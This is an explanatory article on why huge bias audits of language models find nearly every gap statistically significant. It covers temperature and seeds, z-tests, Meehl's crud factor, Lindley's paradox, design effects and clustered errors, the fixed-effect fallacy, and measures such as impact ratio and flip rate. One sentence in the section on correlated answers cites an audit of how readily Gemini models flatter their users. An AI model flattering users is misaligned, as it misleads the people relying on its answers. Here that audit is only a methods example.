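# Statistical and practical significance in very large bias audits of language models

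## What is a very large bias audit, and why is almost every difference in it significant?

A bias audit of a language model compares how the model treats different groups of people. The auditor typically writes a question, such as whether to invite an applicant to interview, and attaches a résumé. The auditor then sends this request to the model several times, changing only the name, so that one version suggests a white man and another a Black woman. Two requests that differ only in the group identity they suggest form a counterfactual pair. If the model recommends 52% of the applicants with one set of names and 50% of those with the other, the audit has found a gap of two percentage points.

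A gap found in an audit of only a few hundred answers may be luck, and significance tests address that concern. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large if the true difference were zero. But audits now run to hundreds of thousands or millions of answers, and at least one has reached 1.9 billion data points. With that many answers, nearly every gap passes the test, including gaps that nobody affected by the model would notice. A significance test does not measure practical significance, which is whether a gap's consequences are large enough to justify acting on it.

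No agreed size defines a very large audit. As a rough guide, when selection rates are near 50%, a gap of one percentage point becomes statistically significant at about 20,000 answers per group.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, in a cycle described in *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026). A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word but sometimes part of one. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. In each cycle, the model takes all the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks the next token, usually by a random draw in which more probable tokens come up more often. The new token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats.

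Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The decoder divides each score s by the temperature T before converting:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on a few tokens, and a high one spreads it out. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives 0.3 as an example of a low temperature and 1 as an example of a high one. At temperature 0, the decoder always takes the top-scoring token. Above 0, sending the same prompt twice can produce two different answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code generation, treats this variation as real uncertainty in the model's output, not as a malfunction.

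The gap an audit measures depends on the model's settings, including temperature, so a result reported without the temperature is incomplete. Suppose a model must answer Yes or No, and for one name the two words have equal scores. At temperature 1, it answers Yes half the time. If another name raises the score of Yes by 0.08, the model answers Yes 52% of the time, a gap of two percentage points. At temperature 0.3, the same increase in score gives a Yes rate of 57%, and at temperature 0 the model always answers Yes for the second name.

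The random draws come from a formula that needs a starting number, the seed. If the model, request, settings and seed are all fixed, the answer should repeat, while a new seed can give a new answer. Hosted services don't guarantee this repetition. Hydari and Iqbal note that low-level numerical routines, and the other requests a server processes in the same batch, can shift the probabilities before any draw takes place. In *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, OpenAI promises outputs that are "mostly deterministic". *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counts 33 models that reject or ignore the temperature setting and a further 25 that accept no seed. Anyone auditing one of those 33 gets a single draw per request at settings the provider chose, which is one good reason to collect many answers.

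### Where the millions come from

The counterfactual pair comes from studies of human employers, in which researchers send out matched applications under different names and count the replies. Prasanna Tambe and colleagues, whose work Knowledge at Wharton summarises, adapted the method because their estimates of the impact ratio were too imprecise for firm conclusions. The impact ratio, a common auditing measure, is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The team changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts and had 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rate them. Women and racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than white men, often by just a few percentage points. The pattern held when the team altered the evaluation prompt or removed the transcripts.

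Researchers can send human employers only so many invented applications before the study becomes too expensive or somebody notices. With a language model, an auditor can generate far more by combining short lists. For example, 100 names, 200 résumés, 10 job adverts and 5 wordings of the request produce 1,000,000 requests for one model and 10 million for ten models. Adding another hundred names would double the total for an afternoon's work and a larger computing bill, and repeating every request with five seeds would then multiply that by five.

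### The test, worked for 50% against 52%

Suppose the model selects 50% of group A and 52% of group B, with the same number of answers for each. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true gap that arises from chance alone. Dividing the measured gap by the standard error gives z:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( p̄ (1 − p̄) (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and p̄ is the selection rate of both groups together, 51% in this case. By convention, a gap is significant at the 5% level when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

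| Answers per group | Standard error (points) | z for a 2-point gap | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.22 | 8.9 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.071 | 28 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0022 | 895 | 0.0044 |

The gap is two percentage points in every row. It is not statistically significant with 1,000 answers per group, but it is far past the threshold for significance with a million. At that size, a gap of 0.14 points would be significant.

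The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers about the same résumé tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of independent answers would.

The p-value converts z into the probability of measuring a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true gap were zero. For z = 0.9 it is about 0.37, and for z = 28 it is about 10⁻¹⁷⁵. A common mistake is to read 0.37 as a 37% chance that the model treats the groups alike. As the mathematics magazine Plus explains, people read it that way because that is the number they want, but the p-value is calculated by assuming there is no difference, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true. A tiny p-value also doesn't imply a large gap, since the same two-point gap produced both p-values.

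A 95% confidence interval is the range of true gaps that the test would not reject at the 5% level. If auditors repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. In the example, the interval runs from −2.4 to 6.4 points with 1,000 answers per group and from 1.86 to 2.14 with a million. The interval is much more useful than a bare p-value because it shows both the size of the gap and the precision of the estimate. However, Sprenger (2013), in *Testing a Precise Null Hypothesis*, objects to treating it as a list of credible values, because it only collects the values that are consistent with the data. Auditors also can't use the interval alone to judge whether 1.86 points is a large gap.

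*When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* (2017) describes most test statistics as the difference divided by the variability, multiplied by some function of the sample size. When an auditor collects more answers, only that function grows. In the two-proportion test it grows with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many answers will shrink the smallest significant gap to a tenth. If the true gap is not zero, the test will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis given enough answers.

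If the true gap were exactly zero, about 5% of audits would report a significant gap, whether they used 1,000 answers or a million. *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for comparing language systems, reports a simulation with samples of 30 to 25,000 and twenty tests at each size. When the true difference was zero, the p-values were spread between 0 and 1 at every sample size. When the true difference was not zero, they approached zero as the sample grew. In one case they did so quickly even though the two medians differed by only about 0.02.

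### Why the true gap is almost never exactly zero

Changing the name in a request changes the model's calculation, because each token enters the model as its own list of hundreds or thousands of numbers and the scores for the next token depend on the whole request. Two names would give exactly the same probability of Yes only if all the resulting small shifts canceled to the last decimal place. The overall gap would be zero only if the differences in probability canceled on average over all the résumés. In the Yes-or-No example at temperature 1, a shift of only 0.0056 in the score moves the rate from 50% to 50.14%, which is about the smallest gap that is statistically significant with a million answers per group.

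Temperature 0 is a partial exception. A small shift in the scores usually leaves the same token on top, so both applicants get the same answer, and an audit with a few hundred résumés may well find a gap of exactly zero. With enough résumés, some will be so close to the boundary between Yes and No that the shift changes the answer, and the changes from Yes to No are unlikely to exactly balance the changes from No to Yes.

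This reasoning also applies to two names from the same group. Names differ in how common they are and what else they suggest about a person, and Barolo notes that tokenisers split rare words, including proper nouns, into several pieces. Some nonzero gap is therefore expected even between Claire and Joanna, so a nonzero gap between Claire and Aisha does not by itself show that the model is responding to ethnicity.

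Psychologists encountered a version of this problem long before language models existed. Paul Meehl argued that in the social sciences everything correlates to some extent with everything else, and he called this the crud factor. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, illustrates it with a 1966 questionnaire of 57,000 high school seniors. He and David Lykken cross-tabulated every pair of 15 variables, including father's occupation, birth order, religion and liking for school, and all 105 tables were statistically significant. When they broke the variables down into 45, 92% of the 990 tables were significant. Meehl insisted that these associations were "facts about the world" rather than false alarms, though some baffled him.

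The argument applies to audits only by analogy, because Meehl exempted pure experiments, in which the researcher assigns the treatment and the subjects' own traits are not under study. An auditor who assigns names at will is running an experiment, though Lykken thought the exemption too generous. The small differences in the Minnesota survey came from the interrelated effects of family, schooling and genes, while those in an audit come from the model's arithmetic. I see no reason to expect a difference of exactly zero in either case, and the test works the same way in both.

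More data also makes a vague theory easier to confirm. Gelman (2026), in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and …*, highlights a contrast from Meehl's earlier work. Physicists test their own theory as the null hypothesis, so better data give the theory more chances to fail. Psychologists instead test the hypothesis of no difference, which they don't believe anyway, so better data make their favoured idea easier to confirm. Meehl estimated how often a researcher would find significant support after picking a theory and two variables at random and guessing a direction. If variables in the field correlate at 0.30 on average and each group has 37 people, this happens about one time in three. With unlimited data the figure approaches one half, which is how often an auditor would be right by tossing a coin to predict which group a model favours.

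Small gaps may still be harmful, even if everything differs a little. *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020), a review of how researchers have used Meehl's idea, notes that they often invoke it to discount tiny but significant effects. Meehl rejected the view that crud is always tiny, and reported typical correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 between the scales of one widely used personality test. His argument implies that merely finding a nonzero gap has no value as evidence, but it doesn't settle whether any particular gap is important.

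### Large samples and Lindley's paradox

Researchers in information systems met this problem when the internet gave them samples of well over 10,000 observations. Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013), in *Too Big to Fail*, warn that p-values quickly approach zero in very large samples, so a researcher who relies on them alone can claim support for results of no practical significance. They surveyed large-sample papers in their field and found that a substantial number supported their hypotheses using only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient. The equivalent in an audit is to write "the model significantly favours women (p < 0.001)" without giving the size of the gap.

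Lindley's paradox is that, in a large enough sample, a significance test can reject the hypothesis of zero difference while a Bayesian analysis of the same data supports it over the alternative. Sprenger illustrates it with an experiment on extrasensory perception, in which a subject claimed to influence a machine that generated zeros and ones. In 104,490,000 trials the machine produced 52,263,471 ones, or 50.018%. That gives z = 3.61 and a p-value of about 0.0003, which is ordinarily strong evidence against pure chance. A Bayesian analysis compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis, and the ratio is called the Bayes factor. If every possible rate of ones is treated as equally likely under the alternative, the Bayes factor is about 12 in favour of pure chance.

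The two results measure different things. With so many trials, an observed rate of 50.018% fits badly with a true rate of exactly 50%, but it fits far worse with a hypothesis that spreads its probability over all rates from 0% to 100%, because nearly all of those rates are far from the observed one. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives the general result that if the test statistic stays fixed while the sample grows, the p-value stays constant and the Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis increases without limit.

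The same calculation works for an audit. Suppose the auditor thinks a nonzero gap would probably be within several points of zero, and represents this by a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. A result with z = 1.96 is reported as p = 0.05 whatever the sample size. With 1,000 answers per group, that result is a gap of 4.4 points, and the data are about twice as probable if the true gap is nonzero as they are if it is zero. With a million answers per group, it is a gap of 0.14 points, and the data are about ten times as probable if the true gap is zero.

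Sprenger criticizes both camps. He argues that any body of data contains small uncontrollable biases, which a significance test cannot distinguish from an effect of scientific interest. He also objects that the Bayesian calculation gives a positive probability to an exact value that nobody seriously believes in, and that reading "exactly zero" as shorthand for "very near zero" fails when the sample is large enough. The second complaint is especially strong for language models because of how a name enters the model's calculation. Wagenmakers and Ly (2022), in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, reply that the paradox does not depend on putting probability on a single point. They also note that the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who described the problem before Lindley did, thought it a mistake to reject at the same multiple of the standard error whatever the sample size. An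 auditor can accept, without joining either camp, that z = 1.96 from a million answers is weaker evidence of a gap worth discussing than z = 1.96 from a thousand.

### What more answers cannot fix, and what the test still does

A larger sample reduces random error but not other errors. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* (2023) cautions that confounding and other biases can produce false discoveries even with strong signals and extensive replication. In the extrasensory experiment, a machine with a very slight mechanical bias toward ones would have given the same result as a gifted subject, and another hundred million trials on that machine would not have distinguished the two explanations.

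Small flaws in an audit's design or scoring can bias its results. If the names chosen for one group also suggest a poorer background, the gap mixes the effects of group identity and class, and collecting more answers won't separate them. Or suppose the script that reads the model's replies counts unreadable ones as rejections, and one group's names draw one percentage point more unreadable replies. If the model selects half the applicants in each group whenever its reply is readable, about half of the extra unreadable replies would have been rejections anyway. With a million answers per group, the audit would report a gap of about 0.5 percentage points, plus or minus 0.14, although the model treated both groups identically in every readable reply. The confidence interval would correctly describe the random error, but it wouldn't show whether the model discriminated.

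Significance tests are still useful in smaller slices of the data. An audit of a million answers may include only 1,000 for each of two names in one occupation. Chance could easily produce a gap of three points between them, and an auditor who didn't run a test could easily mistake it for a real difference. Across the whole audit, a significant result also establishes the direction of the gap, provided the design is sound. The true gap really is zero in one comparison, between two runs of the same requests with different seeds. If the answers are independent and these runs show significant gaps much more than 5% of the time, something in the auditor's procedure is wrong.

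## How many independent observations do a million queries contain?

The worked example of 50% against 52% treated every answer as a separate piece of evidence, but answers in a real audit often share a name or a résumé. A million requests might use only 40 names and 500 résumés, all with one model. Anything peculiar to the name Aisha, such as how the tokeniser splits it, will affect all 25,000 answers about Aisha. Treating these answers as independent is called pseudoreplication. It doesn't change the measured gap, but it makes the standard error too small, so the confidence interval is too narrow and the p-value too low.

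A doctor who takes one patient's blood pressure a thousand times learns a lot about that patient and almost nothing about other patients. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits Hurlbert with the warning against pooling repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they were separate replicates.

### The design effect

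Survey statisticians meet this problem when they interview several people in each village, since neighbours tend to give similar answers. They measure the loss of information with Kish's design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

A cluster is a set of answers that share something, such as a name, and m is the number of answers in each cluster. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance due to differences between clusters. It is 0 if the name makes no difference and 1 if all the answers for a name are identical. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect, and it tells us how many independent answers would carry as much information. The true standard error is the naive one multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

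Suppose an audit uses 40 names, 20 for each group, and ρ is 0.01 within each group.

| Queries per name | Total queries | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 2.0 | 2,010 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 11 | 3,640 |
| 25,000 | 1,000,000 | 251 | 3,984 |
| 250,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,501 | 3,998 |

The million queries carry about as much information as 4,000 independent ones, and another nine million would raise this effective sample size by only 14. It cannot exceed the number of names divided by ρ, the correlation between responses to queries that share a name. With 40 names and ρ = 0.01, that limit is 4,000. For a gap of two percentage points, the naive standard error with a million queries is 0.1 points, which gives z = 20. Correcting for the correlation raises the standard error to 1.6 points and lowers z to 1.3, so the gap is not statistically significant.

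Because m is so large, even a correlation of 0.01 largely determines the effective sample size. When selection rates are near 50%, that correlation means the true rates for names within a group have a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the standard deviation is only one point, ρ is 0.0004, and the effective sample size still can't exceed 100,000.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this reasoning to the evaluation of language models, a field that had largely ignored how other sciences analyse experiments. Its main example was DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Questions about the same passage are related, and allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same correction almost doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, but raised it by only 10% on another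 reading test, so an auditor has to measure the correction for each data set.

Some later papers report how much correlation between answers reduces their own effective sample sizes. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Gemini models flatter their users, collected 8,830 answers to 350 prompts. It reports a correlation of 0.171 within prompts, an effective sample size of about 1,716, and published intervals about 2.3 times too narrow. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies the people that language models mention in their answers, a correlation of 0.258 reduces the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407. It also warns against computing ρ from both groups pooled together. Pooling counts the difference between the groups as variation between clusters, so the correction reduces the effective sample size most when the effect is largest.

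### How strongly do repeated answers correlate?

An auditor can also enlarge an audit by sending each request several times. Answers to the same request differ only because of random draws, and their correlation in recent measurements is far above 0.01.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to judge whether an answer to a question agreed with a reference answer. They used three versions of the prompt and drew ten judgments for each item at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 52,500 judgments. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation (ρ) between judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The effective number for a single item cannot exceed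 1/ρ, and for the most correlated model, going from ten judgments to twenty would raise it by less than 0.01.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similar range, 0.59 to 0.95, when 16 models attempted 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for the typical model by only 14%.

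These correlations may be higher than those in a hiring audit. Grading and programming tasks have right answers, and a model that can answer correctly will usually do so every time. Zhou and colleagues also ran their models at a temperature of 0.3, and they caution that repetition would help more at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty. Repeats could be much less correlated in an audit with many borderline résumés. A small pilot with two or three repeats per request is enough to estimate the correlation.

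Shared templates have the same effect as shared requests. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. When each draw contained 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Auditors who generate résumés from ten templates have the same problem, however many résumés they generate.

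### Where the error in a group gap comes from

A single design effect is too crude for a bias audit because names and documents enter the design differently. Each name belongs to one group, while each résumé goes out under names from every group. If the audit has K names per group, J résumés and n answers per group, the variance of the gap is approximately:

variance of gap ≈ 2σ²(name) / K + τ² / J + 2σ²(residual) / n

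Here σ(name) is the standard deviation of the true selection rates among names in the same group. The document-by-group term, τ, is the standard deviation of the true gap across résumés. The residual covers the random draws and effects specific to particular combinations of name and résumé.

An audit might collect 500,000 yes-or-no answers per group, using 20 names per group and 500 résumés. If the standard deviation is one point across names, five points across the résumés' gaps, and 50 points (the maximum) for a single answer, the names contribute 0.10 squared percentage points to the variance of the estimated gap, the résumés 0.05 and the residual 0.01. The total of 0.16 gives a standard error of 0.4 points, four times the figure calculated by treating every answer as independent. Unlimited further queries with the same names and résumés would reduce the standard error only to 0.39. Doubling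 the number of names with the same number of queries would reduce it to 0.33.

With 20 names per group and a spread of one point between names, the standard error cannot fall below 1 × √(2/20), or about 0.32 points, however many queries the auditor sends. The table shows this minimum for other numbers of names, along with the smallest gap that would be significant with unlimited queries and résumés. With few names, the significance threshold is higher than the usual 1.96 standard errors because the auditor has to estimate the spread from those names.

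| Names per group | Lowest possible standard error (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Published audits differ greatly in how many names they use. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested start-up founders' profiles with 36 names, three for each combination of gender and origin, and acknowledges that this leaves few clusters for comparing origins. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups.

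### What pairing cancels and what it leaves

The variance formula has no term for résumé quality because the auditor used the same résumés for both groups, so a strong résumé raises both groups' rates equally and doesn't affect the difference. If the auditor had given each group its own 500 résumés, and selection rates varied between résumés with a standard deviation of 30 points, differences in quality alone would have added a standard error of 1.9 points. Miller recommends the same technique for comparing two models on one set of questions, and calls the gain in precision "free".

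Pairing does not remove the document-by-group term, which is the variation in the gap from one résumé to another. A name may make no difference for an outstanding candidate but tip the decision for a borderline one, so the average gap depends on how many borderline résumés the auditor happened to include. Pairing also does not remove the variation between names, since no name can appear in both groups.

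Correlation should be handled differently in a paired design. *Who Gets Named* sent every prompt to every model, so a difference between models could not come from one model having received easier prompts. Sharing prompts also made the comparison more precise, so multiplying its standard error by the design effect would have been a correction in the wrong direction. Likewise, an auditor who inflates the error of a paired gap because answers about the same résumé are correlated will understate the evidence. *The Granularity Gap* compared three generations of models prompt by prompt and still found overwhelming differences, despite the much smaller effective sample.

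The benefit of pairing disappears if the groups don't receive matching applications. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, reports that this happened in two of its own wording variations. The groups had received applications of different baseline quality, and the apparent contrast between them reflected that difference.

### Methods for correlated answers

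The simplest remedy is to average the answers within each unit the claim is about. For a claim about names, the auditor calculates one selection rate per name and runs an ordinary t-test on the 40 rates. The audit with 1.9 billion data points similarly averaged its data by entity. If every name has the same number of queries, averaging loses no information that the comparison needs. Averaging also makes the real sample size obvious to readers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) follows this rule by treating the prompt as the unit, even where a model gave 50 answers to each of eight prompts.

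Clustered standard errors keep the individual answers and correct the error afterwards. Miller's formula for an average score is:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different answers in the same cluster, sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores, and s̄ is the overall average. If answers in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows, whereas if the answers are unrelated, the products cancel and it stays the same. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit the researcher sampled or randomised. In a bias audit, that means clustering on both names and documents, which some versions of the method can do simultaneously.

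Correcting for clustering can narrow an interval as well as widen it. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, where models ranked bundles of applications, clustering by bundle changed the widths of the main intervals by between −87% and +114% but didn't change any of the conclusions.

In a cluster bootstrap, the auditor draws names at random with replacement, keeps all the answers for each name drawn, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated gaps estimates the standard error. Resampling individual answers would again treat answers for the same name as independent.

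A mixed model estimates all the sources of variation together:

answer = average + group effect + name effect + document effect + document-by-group effect + residual

The model treats the name and document effects as random draws, estimates how widely they vary, and includes that variation in the standard error of the group effect, which is the quantity of interest. For yes-or-no answers, the model usually predicts the log odds of a yes. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, notes that these models use the collected data directly and handle missing answers better. They are the natural choice when names and documents both matter, because averaging over one of them hides the variation in the other.

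All these methods need a reasonable number of clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a conventional minimum of about 50 for clustered standard errors, and say that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the standard intervals are inadequate below a few hundred data points. This warning applies even to an audit of a million answers if it uses only 40 names, because it then has only 40 data points for a claim about names.

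Qiu measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true score. For the 100 problems from ten templates, intervals that ignored the templates contained it 51% of the time, and cluster bootstrap intervals 85%. For 40 programming tasks from a single software project, the bootstrap intervals never contained it, because with only one cluster there is nothing to resample. Estimating the correlation from other data and widening the naive intervals accordingly raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. An auditor restricted to a few names could likewise use the spread between names from a larger audit, provided the models and tasks are similar.

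### These names, or names in general?

The correct standard error depends on what the auditor wants to claim. If the claim is that a model favours one set of 20 names over another on a particular set of 500 résumés, the names are a fixed effect, because the claim covers only those names. The only uncertainty then comes from randomness in the model's responses, and more queries reduce it without limit. If the claim is that the model favours white applicants over Black applicants, the names are a random effect, because they are a sample of the names such applicants might have. The standard error must then also account for variation between names, which makes it larger. Most audits draw conclusions about groups, so they need this larger standard error.

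Herbert Clark made this argument about psychology experiments in 1973, calling the error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his example, which came from Coleman. An experimenter tests people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds a significantly higher score for nouns. Another experimenter uses different randomly chosen words and finds a significantly higher score for verbs. Each has good evidence about the words they tested, but both are wrong to generalize to all nouns and verbs. Testing more people on the same words would make both experimenters more confident without correcting the error.

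The same thing can happen in an audit with no group difference. Suppose an auditor draws two lists of 20 names from the same ethnic group, where names have a spread of one point, and collects 500,000 answers for each list. The lists will usually have slightly different true averages. The naive test, with its standard error of 0.1 points, would report a significant gap about 55% of the time. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found similar error rates in simulated language experiments, where in extreme cases tests that ignored one source of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should have.

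Social psychologists have the same problem when they use a few photographs to represent a race, an example from *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when people respond to a limited set of stimuli, the chance of detecting a real effect typically does not approach 100%, even with an unlimited number of people. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, almost all research on the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take bolder decisions than individuals, used a single set of decision problems, which later proved highly unrepresentative.

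Clark's critics replied that experimenters rarely pick their words at random. Schuurman (2011) summarises the argument by Raaijmakers and colleagues that careful matching and counterbalancing greatly reduce the bias, so the ordinary test is often good enough. Pairing is a very strong form of matching for documents, and it answers Clark's objection about their overall quality. Names are harder to match, because some differences will remain even if an auditor matches them on how common they are or on the social class they suggest. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a résumé audit with six first names per group, cites evidence that names within a racial group differ in how strongly people associate them with that group.

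The opposite error is also possible. Forster and Dickinson found that the corrected tests were very conservative when items varied little, and names may vary little. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers sent applications to American employers under 76 first names. With sampling error removed, the standard deviation of contact rates across names was about one percentage point, and race and sex explained nearly all of the variation. If language models behaved like those employers, the floor set by the names would be close to zero. They may not, since a model responds to the tokens of a name as well as to what the name suggests about a person. Auditors can easily estimate the spread among names from any audit with a few dozen names per group, and they should publish it.

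Treating names as random doesn't make them a random sample of applicants' names. Auditors usually select names with strong ethnic associations, so even a correct interval covers only such names and may not apply to other signs of identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. The size and even the direction of the measured bias varied with the cue.

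An analyst who pools all the answers may get an interval that is wrong for either kind of claim. In the programming tests by Zhou and colleagues, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. For a claim about the 99 problems in the test, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because pooling treated stable differences in difficulty as random noise.

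*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items and prompt wordings as random but the model as fixed, on the grounds that researchers choose models deliberately and seldom want to generalise to others. That is right for a company auditing the one model it uses, but for a claim that language models in general favour women, each model counts as one observation. The 11 models that Tambe and colleagues tested came from only three developers, so if models from the same developer behave alike, the evidence for such a general claim is closer to three observations than to 11.

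## How is the size of a disparity expressed, and what counts as small?

A correct standard error shows how precisely an audit has measured a gap, but not whether the gap is large. That depends first on the measure used. Suppose one model selects 52% of one group and 50% of another, while a second model, screening for a much more competitive job, selects 2% and 1%. The first model has the larger gap in percentage points, but under the second, the less favoured group is only half as likely to be selected as the other group. An auditor could therefore make either model look worse by choosing the measure.

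### Six measures and what they hide

An effect size is any measure of how large a difference is, as opposed to how certain it is. Six are common in bias audits. Here p₁ is the selection rate of the more selected group and p₂ that of the other:

- percentage-point gap = p₁ − p₂
- impact ratio = p₂ / p₁
- odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]
- Cohen's d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / standard deviation
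- Cohen's h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂
- flip rate = counterfactual pairs in which the decision changes / all counterfactual pairs

Cohen's d suits scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10, and also works for yes-or-no decisions if a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The arcsine in Cohen's h stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates have less room to vary. The table gives all six for both models, first counting selections and then counting rejections.

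| Measure | 52% and 50% selected | 48% and 50% rejected | 2% and 1% selected | 98% and 99% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (points) | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Ratio of lower rate to higher | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Odds ratio | 1.08 | 0.92 | 2.02 | 0.49 |
| Cohen's d | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Cohen's h | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Flip rate | 2% to 98% | 2% to 98% | 1% to 3% | 1% to 3% |

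The percentage-point gap does not show the starting rate, and losing one point matters much more to a group with a 2% chance than to one with a 52% chance. The impact ratio reflects that difference but does not show how many people are affected. With 10,000 applicants per group, the first model selects 200 fewer people from the less favoured group, and the second selects 100 fewer.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. For the second model, the same decisions give a ratio of 0.50 for selections and 0.99 for rejections. The four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that flags ratios below 0.8, would flag only the first. When selection rates are near 50%, the choice makes almost no difference, so auditors can easily overlook the problem until they audit a job with few openings.

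The odds ratio avoids this problem, because counting rejections instead of selections only changes it to its reciprocal (1/2.02, or about 0.495). But readers mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. If a model selects 90% of one group and 80% of another, the odds ratio is 2.25, but members of the first group are only 1.125 times as likely to be selected.

Cohen's d and h have no unit, so an auditor can compare results from different scales. For the same reason, neither measures how many people a gap affects. Cohen's d also depends on which standard deviation goes in the denominator, and a large audit has several to choose from.

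### The flip rate hides direction

The table gives only a range for the flip rate because the selection rates don't determine it. The gap between the selection rates is the share of pairs that flip in one direction minus the share that flip in the other, while the flip rate is the sum of those shares. If the selection rates are 52% and 50%, at least 2% of the pairs must flip, and as many as 98% could if nearly every flip in one direction were matched by one in the other.

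*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) asked five language models to assign urgency levels to emergency patients, using 9,346 pairs of case descriptions that differed in the patient's gender and first name. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs and Gemini-3-Flash in 11.7%. With Nemotron, the woman received the less urgent rating in 92 pairs for every 100 in which the man did. With Gemini, the figure was 134. These figures imply a net gap of about 1.8 percentage points against men for Nemotron and about 1.7 against women for Gemini. The two gaps are almost the same size, although Nemotron changed its rating nearly four times as often.

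A flip can also help the person. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested its method on two standard data sets. In Adult, which comes from census records, 8.0% of decisions flipped, but only 0.90% were harmful, meaning that the person would have advanced if not for a protected attribute. In COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants, 2.7% flipped and 2.65% were harmful. COMPAS therefore had about a third of Adult's flip rate but about three times its rate of harmful flips.

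Even a flip rate with a direction should be compared with a baseline. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, audited models that choose from a list of options instead of writing text. Reordering the options flipped 0.0% to 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), changing demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average across 11 models, less than the 5% the audit allowed for noise.

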